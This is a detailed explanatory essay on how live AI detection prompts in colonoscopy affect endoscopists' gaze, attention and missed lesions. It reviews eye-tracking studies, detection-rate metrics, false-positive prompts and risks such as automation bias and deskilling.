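# How live AI prompts in endoscopy affect clinicians' attention and missed findings

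## How a live detection prompt works and how lesions are missed

Colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a small camera on the end of a flexible tube. Doctors use it to investigate symptoms and to prevent colorectal cancer, since the endoscopist (the doctor who steers the tube) can remove a precancerous growth in the same session. Endoscopists overlook some of these growths, and several companies now sell computer-aided detection (CADe) software, which analyses the video live and draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining). Related software, called computer-aided diagnosis (CADx), estimates what type of polyp the endoscopist has found. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh, who work for the manufacturer of GI Genius, report in *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods* (2023) that it was the first CADe product and reached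 Europe in 2019 and the United States in 2021.

A prompt is any live signal from such software, whether a box or a sound. Because it reaches the endoscopist during the search, it can add a finding and may also change where they look next and how hard they look at the parts of the picture that have no box. Over months, it may also change how well they search when the software is off.

### The withdrawal, and what endoscopists look for

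Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Human-Centered AI-assisted Colonoscopy System in Australia*, observed a colonoscopy at a South Australian hospital and interviewed three gastroenterologists. The endoscopist first advances the tube to the caecum, the pouch where the large bowel begins. Most of the searching happens during withdrawal, when the endoscopist slowly pulls the tube back and inspects the lining, stopping at each polyp to view it closely, photograph it and decide whether to leave it or remove it for the pathologist. The whole procedure takes 30 to 60 minutes, and withdrawal should ideally take more than seven minutes.

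The colon has folds and sharp bends, and part of its lining is always out of sight. Chen and colleagues' interviewees said that polyps are hardest to spot behind folds, in known blind areas such as the bend near the liver, far from the lens, or at the edge of the picture. Small and flat polyps are hard to spot even in plain view.

The main target is the adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancer. About 80–85% of colorectal cancers start as adenomas, according to *Real-time colorectal polyp detection using a novel computer-aided detection system (CADe)*. The other 15–20% develop by a different route, and their most important precursor is the sessile serrated lesion, a flat, pale growth that is easy to overlook. Doctors classify the more dangerous adenomas as advanced, meaning they measure at least 10 mm or have tissue features that make cancer more likely.

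The evidence for removing adenomas is old and fairly strong. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps* traces it to the US National Polyp Study of 1993, which showed that removal could lower the incidence of colorectal cancer. *Detection of colorectal lesions during colonoscopy* cites a 53% reduction in deaths from the disease.

### Counting what endoscopists find

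Cancers that follow a missed lesion can take years to appear, so hospitals judge endoscopists by what they find. The standard measure is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (Jain, Javier and colleagues, 2026) cites a large retrospective study in which each one-point rise in ADR went with a 3% lower risk of interval cancer, meaning cancer that appears after a clear colonoscopy and before the next one is due. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* reports that, in a Polish screening programme, patients of endoscopists with an ADR below 11% had about eleven times the interval-cancer risk of patients whose endoscopists reached 20% or more. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 87, so the size of the difference is much less certain than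 its direction. The minimum ADR is now 25% under European standards and 35% under American ones.

It is less clear whether cancer risk keeps falling as ADR rises. Jain and colleagues report that it does, even above 35–40%. But a Polish observational study by Pilonis and colleagues, summarised by Healio (2025), looked at physicians whose ADR improved and found fewer cancers among their patients only when the physician had started below 26%. Both findings can be true, since the first compares good endoscopists with very good ones and the second follows individual endoscopists as they improve. Still, the Polish result is a reason not to assume that every extra adenoma software finds prevents a cancer.

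ADR also counts a patient with one adenoma the same as a patient with several, so an endoscopist who becomes less attentive after finding the first can miss others without lowering their ADR. Adenomas per colonoscopy (APC), the mean number found per examination, corrects for this. Suppose two endoscopists each examine 100 patients and find adenomas in 30 of them, but one finds 30 adenomas in total and the other finds 60. Both have an ADR of 30%, but their APCs are 0.3 and 0.6.

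Neither number measures how many lesions were missed. Researchers estimate that with tandem colonoscopy, in which the same patient has two examinations in one session. The adenoma miss rate is the number of adenomas found only in the second examination, divided by the total found across both. *Real-time colorectal polyp detection* cites miss rates of 22–26% from earlier studies. Endoscopists missed 26–28% of adenomas of 5 mm or less, but only 2–6% of those above 10 mm. These rates are probably underestimates, because they exclude adenomas missed in both examinations.

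When the software is on, all of these measures reflect the combined performance of the endoscopist and the software. A good ADR with CADe does not show which of them found the adenomas, or whether the endoscopist would have noticed any that the software did not mark.

### From video frame to box

Cherubini and Ngo Dinh describe how GI Genius handles the video. Krenzer, Banck and colleagues (2023) describe the inner workings of an open-source detector in *A Real-Time Polyp-Detection System with Clinical Application in Colonoscopy*. Together, the two accounts cover the steps from video to prompt fairly completely.

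The endoscope delivers 50 to 60 still images, or frames, per second, and each stays on the monitor for 17 to 20 milliseconds. GI Genius sends one copy of this stream straight to the monitor with a delay of about a millionth of a second, so the AI's processing doesn't hold up the picture the endoscopist steers by. It sends another copy to a neural network, which needs about 10 milliseconds to process a frame, and any resulting box appears on the next frame.

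Krenzer and colleagues' system shrinks each frame to 640 by 640 pixels, and its network then proposes rectangles that might contain a polyp. Each rectangle has a confidence score for how strongly that patch resembles the polyps in the training data. The team trained and tested the system on more than 500,000 images with polyps outlined.

A single frame is unreliable because the picture blurs whenever the tube moves. The software therefore compares each rectangle with those in the preceding frames. If their position, shape, appearance and score agree well enough, it treats them as one object and averages the scores. It then discards rectangles that fall below set thresholds. Krenzer and colleagues tried several cut-offs for the score that measures how well rectangles in successive frames match, and 0.2 worked best.

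Raising the threshold reduces false prompts from folds, bubbles and stool, but leaves more polyps unmarked. GI Genius shows either a box or no box, so the endoscopist cannot tell from the display whether an unmarked patch scored just below the threshold or close to zero.

Prompts differ by manufacturer. The current GI Genius shows a green square and plays a short sound, according to its US Food and Drug Administration clearance summary (FDA, 2024). Chen and colleagues report that EndoBRAIN sounds an alert and highlights the corners of the image in yellow, while CAD EYE can show boxes, a circle around the picture, or a separate map showing the position of the suspected polyp.

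After the prompt appears, the colonoscopist can inspect the spot more closely and decide whether to ignore, biopsy or remove whatever is there, as the *Trial protocol for COLO‐DETECT* sets out. GI Genius marks only what is within the camera's field of view, according to the FDA's *Medical device aids clinicians in detecting potential irregularities during colon cancer screening*, so it cannot mark a lesion hidden behind a fold.

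How often the software marks a real polyp depends on what counts as a mark. The makers of GI Genius tested it on 150 recorded colonoscopies containing 338 polyps. Version 2 caught 100% of them if a box on a single frame counts, but a single frame lasts a fiftieth of a second, which is too short to be much use. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh prefer a stricter test, in which the box has to appear no later than the moment when the average expert, from a panel of five, noticed the polyp. Version 2 scored 86.5% on that test. For a later version, the FDA lists a sensitivity of 88% per lesion, with a box on only 60% of the frames in which a polyp was visible, so a typical box appears and disappears while the polyp is in view.

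When the system marks a polyp, the box usually appears before an endoscopist would notice the polyp. The FDA's 2021 review, reproduced in Innolitics' *GI Genius*, found an average lead of 1.27 seconds over the average endoscopist. The endoscopists in that comparison were watching video clips, not steering an endoscope, so the lead could differ in a real examination. But if it is about a second, the endoscopist will often see the box before forming their own opinion.

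### Four ways to miss a lesion

A lesion may stay hidden behind a fold or under a pool of fluid, where neither the endoscopist nor the software can detect it. Wide-angle lenses and attachments can help with blind spots, but *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps* points out that doctors miss polyps even on fully exposed lining, because the polyps are small, flat or almost the same colour as their surroundings.

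Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, used an eye-tracker to test whether people had looked at the polyps they missed on screen. Seven trainees and four medical students viewed still images containing 25 polyps, most of them flat. The researchers had taken the images from moments when an expert had only just noticed the polyp. Participants searched each image for 12 seconds and then marked anything suspicious. The researchers classed an unmarked polyp as a gaze error if the participant's gaze had never rested on it, and as a cognitive error if it had.

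Cognitive errors made up 101 of the 154 misses (65.6%). The share was higher among trainees (73%) than among students (55%), which suggests that as people gain experience, they learn where to look before they learn to recognize what they see.

I would not apply the two-thirds figure to a live examination. Participants had twelve seconds to look at each still image, but a polyp may cross the screen in much less time during withdrawal, so misses from not looking are probably more common there. The researchers also counted a pause of 50 milliseconds as looking, which is a low threshold, and no experts took part. The experiment does show that looking at a polyp and recognising it are separate steps, and that people fail at both.

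A box could help with either failure. It can draw the endoscopist's gaze to a polyp they had not looked at. If they have already looked at the polyp and seen nothing, the box helps only if they change their mind.

CADe also makes a new kind of miss possible, in which the software marks a real lesion and the endoscopist dismisses the mark. This mistake is understandable because the software also marks harmless folds and bubbles many times in each examination, and the endoscopist has to dismiss nearly all of those marks.

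### A formula for the share found

A simple formula puts these misses together:

share found = e × [a × h1 + (1 − a) × h0]

Here e is the chance that the lesion comes into view, and a is the chance that the AI marks a visible lesion. If the AI marks it, h1 is the chance that the clinician accepts the mark. If the AI misses it, h0 is the chance that the clinician finds it anyway. h0, the catch rate on AI misses, is the most direct measure of whether the clinician is still acting as a check on the software. It does not distinguish between lesions the clinician did not look at and lesions the clinician did not recognise.

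Suppose e = 0.90, a = 0.95, h1 = 0.95 and h0 = 0.50, values invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 lesions, 100 never come into view. The AI marks 855 of the remaining 900, and the clinician accepts about 812 of those marks and dismisses 43. The clinician also finds about half of the 45 visible lesions that the AI doesn't mark. In total, the clinician detects about 835 lesions, or 83.5%.

| Illustrative case | Share of lesions found |
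|---|---|
| Starting values | 83.5% |
| h0 halved, from 0.50 to 0.25 | 82.4% |
| h0 reduced to zero | 81.2% |
| e lowered, from 0.90 to 0.85 | 78.8% |

If the clinician becomes half as good at catching what the AI misses, the total drops by 1.1 percentage points. Even if the clinician catches none of those lesions, and so provides no oversight in this respect, the total is still 81.2%. A small decline in how much of the lining comes into view lowers the total far more. Overall detection is therefore a very poor measure of lost oversight, and ADR can be excellent in a trial even as h0 collapses.

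This is because the formula multiplies any change in h0 by e × (1 − a), which is 0.045 here. Better software makes that factor smaller, so it becomes harder to tell from the total whether anybody is still checking.

The factor is larger for some lesions, however. Ahmad and colleagues also ran a detection network on video clips of 39 subtle polyps, more than half of them sessile serrated lesions. The network found 79.5% of the polyps, compared with 30% for the trainees and 15% for the students. With a at 0.795 and everything else as before, halving h0 causes a loss of 4.6 points instead of 1.1. An average over all adenomas would hide most of that loss, because most adenomas are small and many are easy for the software to detect.

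The formula treats e as fixed, but CADe might change it. Cherubini and Ngo Dinh hope that CADe will free endoscopists to concentrate on steering and exposing the lining, which would raise e. Endoscopists who trust the software to find everything might equally steer with less care, which would lower it. The formula also doesn't specify how large h0 should be. If the AI mainly misses lesions that people also find hard to spot, h0 will be low even for a clinician who is paying full attention. Chen and colleagues' interviewees thought that the difficulties often differ, because poor lighting, stool or water can confuse the software where a trained endoscopist would cope. In that case, an attentive clinician can catch many of the lesions the AI misses, so a lapse in attention would leave more of them undetected.

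### Automation bias, attention narrowing and deskilling

People who worry about live prompts usually mean one of three effects, and evidence for one is often cited in support of another.

Automation bias is undue reliance on a machine. It can lead a clinician to accept a wrong prompt, such as by removing harmless tissue because the AI drew a box around it (an error of commission), or to overlook something because the AI did not mark it (an error of omission). To show that automation bias caused either error, a researcher needs cases in which the AI is known to be wrong and evidence of how clinicians handle the same cases without it. A low h0 alone does not establish omission errors from automation bias, because the lesions may be hard to detect. The formula does not capture commission errors because it counts only real lesions.

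Attention narrowing means that an endoscopist inspects less of the image because they are looking at prompts or waiting for them. Evidence for it has to come from recordings of where endoscopists look. Narrowing does not necessarily mean more missed lesions, since an endoscopist whose gaze travels less might be neglecting the edges of the image or might just be searching efficiently.

Deskilling is a lasting loss of unaided ability after routine use of the software. Studies can test for it by comparing examinations done with the software off before and after months of use, preferably alongside endoscopists who never had it. Prompts could cause endoscopists to miss lesions on the first day of use, without any deskilling, and an endoscopist could lose some unaided skill while still performing as well as ever with the software on.

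Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, show how easily the three are confused. They compared unaided examinations before and after four Polish centres introduced CADe, which is the right comparison for deskilling, and suggested that over-reliance caused the decline they saw. In support, they cited one experiment in which eye movements shrank while CADe was running and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. Both experiments concern behaviour when the software is present or expected, so they don't test whether endoscopists have lost an ability when they know the software is off.

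The US FDA's rule for this class of device, published in the Federal Register (2023), lists false positives and false negatives "due to user overreliance on the device" among the risks to health. The rule requires clinical performance testing and several other measures to address algorithm failures. For overreliance, it requires label warnings and a usability assessment, but it does not require manufacturers to measure how many of the AI's misses clinicians still catch.

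## Eye movements with and without detection boxes

Researchers test for attention narrowing with eye-trackers, which record many times a second where on the screen a person is looking. From these recordings, they can work out where the gaze rests, how soon it reaches a polyp and how far it travels in total.

### Where successful endoscopists look

Lami, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Gaze patterns hold key to unlocking successful search strategies*, had 18 endoscopists wear eye-tracking glasses during the first two minutes of withdrawal. They compared the recordings with each endoscopist's polyp detection rate, which works like ADR but counts polyps of any kind. They divided the picture into a three-by-three grid, centred once on the screen and once on the lumen (the open channel of the bowel). Endoscopists who spent more time looking at the eight outer squares tended to have higher detection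 rates, with a correlation of 0.56 for the screen grid and 0.62 for the lumen grid. Time spent looking outwards therefore accounted for roughly a third of the variation between endoscopists. Those who looked more along the "bottom U", a band across the bottom and up the sides of the screen, also tended to have higher detection rates.

This is plausible, since the lining is mostly around the edge of the picture and the middle is often just the dark channel ahead. But the group included both novices and experienced endoscopists, as NEJM Journal Watch points out, and experience could explain both the gaze pattern and the polyps. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* (Sivananthan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study in which 20 novices and 14 experienced endoscopists watched the same withdrawal video. The experienced group directed 23% of their fixations (pauses of the gaze) at the periphery,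 compared with 13% for the novices.

The same review includes a 2010 study with the opposite result. Among 11 endoscopists watching three-minute videos, those with higher ADRs spent more time looking at the centre of the screen. Sivananthan and colleagues attribute the conflict to the small sample and the early technology, although a sample of 18 is also small. Better evidence comes from experiments that change where people look. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), in *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, reports a randomised trial in Japan in which prompting endoscopists to look outwards raised ADR. So looking outwards probably helps, and a detection box that kept the gaze away from the edges could do harm.

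### An experiment with 29 video clips

In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tested whether CADe changes how people search. They showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 endoscopy staff, 10 of them novices. Seventeen videos contained a single polyp. The other 12 contained no polyp, but the software had wrongly drawn a box in each. The box lasted less than a second in five of these videos, one to three seconds in three, and longer in four.

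Participants watched all the clips twice, once with boxes from a 2020 version of GI Genius and once without, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. The software's sound was off. Some had the boxes in the first session and others in the second, with three weeks between sessions so that they would forget the clips. This crossover design compares each person's results with and without the boxes, and it keeps practice from favouring one condition. Reaction times in the two sessions gave no sign that people remembered the clips.

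| Median result | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps found, out of 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Time to report a polyp | 2.97 s | 2.90 s |
| Normal lining reported as a polyp | 4 cases | 6 cases |
| Eye travel, all clips | 248.9 cm | 232.7 cm |
| Eye travel, clips without a polyp | 369.0 cm | 329.8 cm |

The software took a median of 1.16 seconds to mark a polyp, about 1.8 seconds less than participants needed without it, and was faster than even the six quickest participants. Yet participants with the boxes reported polyps no sooner than those without them, and the difference of 0.07 seconds was well within what chance could produce. The boxes did not significantly speed up either the novices or the experienced staff.

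Participants found 16 of 17 polyps without the boxes, which left hardly any room for improvement. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether boxes help people find polyps. It also could not have detected much harm, since few of the polyps were hard enough to spot that a lapse in attention would matter.

The rise in false calls is more informative because the same people judged the same lining with and without the boxes, which is the comparison needed to show errors of commission. They made more false calls in clips where the wrong box stayed up for over a second than in clips where it only flashed. In a real examination, an endoscopist who suspected a polyp could move closer or wash the spot before deciding, so the number of false calls may be different in practice.

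### Earlier looks without earlier decisions

The lack of a gain in speed is surprising, because other experiments suggest that boxes bring the eyes to a polyp sooner. Sivananthan and colleagues describe two. In one, ten endoscopists watched 50 clips, and their gaze reached the lesion after 0.69 seconds with CADe and 0.85 seconds without. In the other, researchers drew green boxes around the polyps to imitate a perfect detector. With the boxes, nine doctors in specialist training looked at 93% of the polyps, compared with 81% without them, and their gaze reached the polyps in 0.95 seconds rather than 1.53.

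Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy*, found a smaller effect with EndoAdd, a Chinese CADe product. Five endoscopists watched 60 clips containing 41 lesions. Their gaze rested on the lesion in 98% of cases without boxes and 99% with them, and reached it about 0.15 seconds earlier with boxes. That gain is uncertain because everyone watched the clips without boxes first and may have remembered some of them when they watched again with boxes two weeks later. The three senior endoscopists were faster with boxes and the two novices slightly slower, but with only five people this difference could easily be chance.

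These experiments timed eye movements, whereas Troya and colleagues timed a button press, which comes only after the person has looked and decided. A box might save the viewer a few tenths of a second in looking, but they might then lose about as much time working out whether the box is a false one. Troya and colleagues suggest this explanation. It would also explain why the imitation detector did so well, because it never drew a false box and so nobody had a reason to doubt it.

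Radiologists have seen something similar with CT colonography, which uses X-ray scans of the bowel to find polyps. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study in which detection marks drew radiologists' gaze to polyps sooner but made them spend longer on each scan.

### Were people waiting for a box?

With detection boxes on, the median distance participants' eyes travelled fell by 6.5% across all clips and by 10.6% in clips without a polyp. These figures come from 17 of the 21 participants, because prescription glasses interfered with eye tracking for the other four. Troya and colleagues suggest that people searched less and kept their gaze more concentrated, "presumably waiting for a bounding box to appear". They add that this might be efficient but risks missing a polyp the software does not mark.

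Eye travel dropped more in the clips without a polyp, where participants had nothing to find and should have kept searching. Waiting for the boxes would explain this, but all of those clips also contained false boxes, which could have shortened eye travel simply by attracting attention when they appeared. Participants looked at a false box for about 44% of the time it was on screen, and their eyes were not travelling while they rested on it. Luo and colleagues also found that a false box often draws the gaze and holds it for about a second.

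The difference between novices and experienced staff is weak evidence against this alternative. Novices looked at the false boxes for longer than experienced staff did, so if the boxes alone were responsible, the novices' eye travel should have fallen more. But their median fell by about 3%, compared with 8% for the experienced staff. The gaze data included only nine novices and eight experienced participants, too few for this comparison to rule the alternative in or out.

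Two further checks would better distinguish the explanations. The first is to measure eye travel only in the stretches of video before any box appears. If people are waiting for a box, their gaze should already travel less then. The second is to compare how long people took, with and without boxes, to report the polyps that the software marked late. People who rely on the boxes should be slower on these polyps when the software is on. The overall reaction times are weak evidence against waiting, since people with the boxes were no slower on average and found as many polyps.

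Participants also knew in advance whether a session would include boxes, which is realistic because endoscopists know this in practice too. But the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of seeing boxes from the effect of expecting them. To do that, researchers would need a third session in which they told participants the software was running but showed them no boxes.

Nobody in the experiment steered an endoscope, either. During a real withdrawal, an endoscopist who notices a suspicious fold can turn the tip towards it and look behind it. Someone who searches the edges of the picture less might therefore also expose less of the lining, which would lower e in the formula above. It is equally possible that steering keeps endoscopists looking around the picture whether or not the software is on. Short clips cannot show which of these happens, or whether people become less vigilant over the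 several minutes of a real withdrawal.

### Whether shorter eye travel is bad

Even if CADe shortens eye travel, that may not make endoscopists miss more. In *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025) found that shorter eye movements were associated with finding adenomas. They analysed 158 live colonoscopies by five experienced endoscopists, using recordings from a trial that had tried to guide endoscopists' gaze towards the edges of the screen. An eye-tracker recorded gaze position every 30 milliseconds, and the researchers excluded time spent examining or removing polyps.

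The endoscopist's gaze moved an average of 29.9 pixels between readings in the 83 examinations in which they found an adenoma, about 10% less than the 33.3 pixels in the other 75. Troya and colleagues found a drop of about the same size in the clips without a polyp, but in these examinations the shorter movements accompanied a better result. The gap was wider for sessile serrated lesions, with movements of 26.6 pixels when the endoscopist found one and 32.1 when they did not.

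A slow, careful search could plausibly find more than a quick one that jumps about, but the study does not prove this. An examination counted as unsuccessful even if the patient had no adenoma to find, and the patients with adenomas were more often men. Finding one adenoma may also make an endoscopist search more slowly afterwards. When the researchers adjusted for sex, withdrawal time and several other factors, average movements below 30 pixels were still associated with 4.6 times the odds of finding an adenoma, but the confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 20. The reported average for the vertical part of the movement is also larger than the average for the total movement, which is impossible if both figures describe the same movements.

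Sivananthan and colleagues, however, mention an early study in which three experts moved their eyes faster than trainees did while watching colonoscopy videos. The study is too small to outweigh the live recordings, but it is a reason not to treat slow eye movements as a sign of skill.

Where endoscopists look seems to be more reliably linked to detection than how far their gaze travels. In the recordings by Ishibashi and colleagues, endoscopists directed 13.7% of their gaze at the bottom row of a six-by-six grid when they found an adenoma, and 9.6% when they did not. The difference for the whole outer edge was small and could have been due to chance. The bottom-row result partly matches Lami and colleagues' finding that looking towards the bottom and sides went with higher detection.

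Total eye travel doesn't show where an endoscopist looked. Two endoscopists could move their gaze the same short distance, one usefully along the bottom edge and the other only within the centre, neglecting the edges. Troya and colleagues published maps of where people looked, but only for one novice and one experienced participant watching a single clip. Their main result therefore shows that gaze travelled less, but not that attention narrowed.

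### Polyps that are hard for both

Another result from Troya and colleagues bears directly on whether a clinician can catch what the AI misses. They compared the five polyps that the software was slowest to mark with the five that participants were slowest to report without help. Four polyps were on both lists. If the lists were unrelated, an overlap that large among 17 polyps would happen only about 1% of the time.

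This suggests that the same polyps were often hard for both the software and the participants to detect, whereas Chen and colleagues' interviewees thought that what is hard for software often differs from what is hard for people. If polyps that the software misses altogether also tend to be hard for people, a low catch rate on AI misses (h0) may be due to the difficulty of those polyps rather than inattention.

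The interviewees could still be right about other polyps. The clock in the experiment started when a polyp first appeared, so one that was small and far away at that point would take everybody longer to find. Marking a polyp after five seconds is also different from missing it. To measure the overlap properly, researchers would need to take a set of polyps that the AI never marks and record how many of them people find without AI.

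### Evidence from live examinations

In *Measuring gaze patterns during colonoscopy*, Dik, Hooge and colleagues (2016) tracked the eye movements of ten endoscopists, who each performed two real colonoscopies. Live comparisons of gaze with and without CADe came much later.

Luo and colleagues recorded nine senior endoscopists during 42 live examinations with CADe. The software marked all 60 lesions that experts later identified in the recordings, but the endoscopist's gaze rested inside the box for at least a tenth of a second for only 52 of them (87%). In their video experiment, the figure was 99%. Inaccurate tracking may account for some of the difference, and an endoscopist can notice a polyp while looking just beside it. Still, the difference suggests that people look at marked lesions more reliably when watching clips than when also steering the endoscope. Because all the live examinations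 used CADe, these recordings cannot show whether the software made the endoscopists search less widely.

A Dutch study called REVEAL set out to make that comparison. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI )Assisted Polyp Detection* describes endoscopists wearing eye-tracking glasses during colonoscopies with and without a CADe system called Discovery. According to the trial-listing website Syfrah (2022), the study ran from June to November 2024 with a target of 52 participants. Its main outcome is the average time spent looking at each area of interest, which would test narrowing more directly than eye travel. The registration, last updated in August 2025, contains no results and does not list adenoma detection as an outcome. The study is also observational, so examinations with and without the software might differ in other ways.

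Ito, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Impact of Computer‐Aided Detection on Endoscopist's Gaze‐Shift Distance During Colonoscopy*. Randomisation makes it much easier to attribute a difference in eye movements to the software. Luo and colleagues cite the trial, along with Troya's experiment and two other studies, as evidence that CADe can alter visual search and affect how endoscopists respond to marked areas. Their description is too general to confirm the narrowing, because it omits the direction and size of the change in gaze and whether detection changed.

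The direction of any change in gaze-shift distance would not be enough to show whether CADe made the search more careful. The 2025 analysis, which shares several authors with the trial, linked shorter eye movements to finding adenomas, so a shorter gaze-shift distance with CADe could reflect a more careful search. Troya and colleagues would have reason to interpret the same result as endoscopists waiting for a box to appear. To distinguish these explanations, a trial would have to report how much of the image endoscopists inspected and how many of the lesions without a box they found.

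## What a false alarm does to the endoscopist's gaze

In the experiment with 29 video clips, false boxes may have reduced how far people's eyes travelled by holding their attention. Luo and colleagues measured how much attention each false box takes, using recordings from *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The recordings cover the five endoscopists who watched 60 clips with and without boxes, and the nine who performed 42 live examinations with EndoAdd running. An eye-tracker recorded gaze position 30 times a second.

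### How the study defined a diverted gaze

Two experts reviewed all the recordings and noted when each lesion entered and left view. A box counted as a false prompt if it appeared while no lesion was on screen and lasted at least two frames. A box around a fold while a polyp was visible elsewhere did not count, so the study somewhat undercounts false prompts. It may also overstate detection in reporting that the software marked all 60 lesions in the live examinations, since any box on screen while the lesion was visible counted as marking it.

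The researchers then followed the gaze for five seconds after each false prompt appeared. They classed a prompt as attracting the gaze if, within the first half second, the gaze moved steadily closer to the box for at least a tenth of a second, even if it never reached the box. They defined occupation as the time from the start of that movement until the gaze recovered. The gaze had recovered once it had stopped approaching the box for at least a fifth of a second and, if it had entered the area near the box, had also left that area. The researchers divided the screen into 25 cells and defined the area near the box as the cell containing its centre.

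| | Video clips | Live examinations |
|---|---|---|
| False prompts analysed | 28, each seen by 5 people | 817 |
| Share that attracted the gaze | 48.6% | 65.2% |
| Median time the prompt was on screen | 33 ms | 267 ms |
| Median occupation | 1,000 ms | 1,100 ms |

In the clips, a box that appeared for a thirtieth of a second could occupy the gaze for about a second. Luo and colleagues also divide the occupation time by the prompt's time on screen. The median ratio was 17.6 in the clips and 5.2 in the live examinations. These ratios are large mainly because the prompts were short, and the absolute times are easier to interpret.

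The live figure of 65% is not far below the 87% of lesions that the same endoscopists looked at, but the two are only loosely comparable, because a lesion counted as looked at only if the gaze rested inside the box. Ishibashi, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Analysis to Determine the Endoscopist’s Recognition Rate*, also used eye tracking to study how often endoscopists recognise the places that AI marks. Such rates need to be calculated separately for lesions and false prompts, because overlooking a box around a fold does no harm.

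### Looks that would have happened anyway

During any search, the eyes jump to a new spot several times a second, so some jumps will go towards a box by coincidence. The researchers could have estimated how many by applying the same definition to the session without boxes, in which the same people saw the same lining, but they did not report this figure. They found that the gaze moved an average of 25.7 pixels closer to the spot when the box was visible than when it was not, which is about half a centimetre on their 15.6-inch monitor. This suggests that the boxes did attract the gaze, but only slightly on average, and it does not show how much of the 48.6% was coincidence. The fixed viewing order could also have affected this comparison.

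The live examinations had no comparison without boxes. A fold that looks enough like a polyp to trigger a prompt may also catch an endoscopist's eye unaided. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than experienced endoscopists* that endoscopists also mistake normal tissue for polyps, and that the software they tested on still images did so no more often than experienced endoscopists. Some of the 533 live prompts that attracted the gaze therefore probably marked places the endoscopist would have looked at anyway.

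False prompts stayed on screen eight times as long in the live examinations as in the clips, yet the gaze stayed only a tenth of a second longer. People may need about a second to judge a suspicious spot, however long the box lasts. But a second may also be roughly how long the gaze usually stays in one part of the screen during a search. The session without boxes could have helped to settle this too.

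Laboratory research makes it plausible that false prompts draw the endoscopist's gaze. Luo and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Theeuwes, Kramer and colleagues, *Our eyes do not always go where we want them to go*, as evidence that an irrelevant object can capture the gaze if it appears suddenly, even when the person is searching for something else. If false prompts work this way, endoscopists cannot ignore them at will. A review on Encyclopedia.pub recommends training endoscopists to recognise and ignore false positives, but training might shorten the look without preventing it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a detection box is relevant to the search and an endoscopist may look at it on purpose.

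In the clips, false prompts attracted the gaze of the three senior endoscopists 52% of the time, compared with 43% for the two novices. This small sample is weak evidence that seniors are more easily distracted, but it gives no sign that endoscopists learn to ignore false prompts as they gain experience.

### How much of a withdrawal false prompts take up

The 42 live examinations included 294.9 minutes of withdrawal, or about seven minutes each. There were 817 false prompts, or 2.77 a minute, which is about 19 per examination. Endoscopists looked at about 13 of those 19 for 1.1 seconds each, which took up roughly 14 seconds, or 3% of the withdrawal.

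This estimate could be too low because multiplying by the median gives too little weight to the longest looks. The median also excludes 72 of the 533 prompts that attracted the gaze, because the gaze had not recovered when the five-second observation period ended. If each of those had taken five seconds, the total would rise to about 21 seconds, or 5% of the withdrawal. The estimate could also be too high, because some of the looks would have happened anyway and some time may have been counted twice when two prompts appeared close together.

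The experts found 60 lesions in these examinations, so only about one prompt episode in 15 marked a lesion. This estimate counts each lesion as one episode, however long it was in view. Boxes often disappear and reappear while a polyp is on screen, so the share of individual boxes that marked a lesion was probably higher.

In the clips, the gaze reached lesions 148 milliseconds sooner with boxes. If the same were true in live examinations, which had 1.4 lesions on average, the software would save about a fifth of a second per examination and add 14 seconds of looking at folds. It would be a very poor way to save time, but the extra seconds are easily justified if a box reveals even one adenoma that the endoscopist would have missed.

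More importantly, the endoscopist could miss a lesion while looking at a false prompt. If these looks come at random moments and take up 3% of the withdrawal, about one lesion in 30 will first appear during one of them. Many of those lesions will still be visible a second later, so this kind of distraction should cause few misses. The risk would be greater if false prompts clustered where lesions are hard to see, such as among folds or in a poorly cleaned bowel. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether endoscopists missed anything because of a false prompt.

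An earlier study found that false positives caused a shorter delay. Anderloni, Craviotto, Lamonaca and colleagues (2020), in *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy*, reviewed 40 recordings of examinations with GI Genius and found 27.3 false positives per examination. The bowel wall caused 88% of them, and stool, bubbles and other contents caused the rest. Only 1.6 per examination led the endoscopist to explore further, for an average of 4.8 seconds. A summary by Medtronic, which sells GI Genius, also titled *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy*, adds that 14 of the 62 false positives that took up time lasted more than three seconds. Anderloni and colleagues conclude that false positives lengthen the withdrawal by a negligible 1%, because endoscopists immediately discard most of them.

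They judged this from the endoscopy video, however, which does not show where the endoscopist was looking. An endoscopist who looked at a box for a second while continuing to withdraw the scope would seem to have dismissed it immediately. False positives could therefore add only 1% to the withdrawal time even if the endoscopist spent 3% of it looking at them.

### What counts as a false positive

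Published false-positive counts vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about how long a box must stay on screen to count. Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* that one common definition includes every activation, however brief. For *Benchmarking definitions of false-positive alerts during computer-aided polyp detection in colonoscopy*, Holzwanger, Bilal and colleagues (2021) ran software from Wision AI on recordings of 62 colonoscopies and timed every false box with a stopwatch. They counted 1,635 false boxes, or about 26 per examination. Of these, 1,498 lasted less than half a second, and only three lasted two seconds or more.

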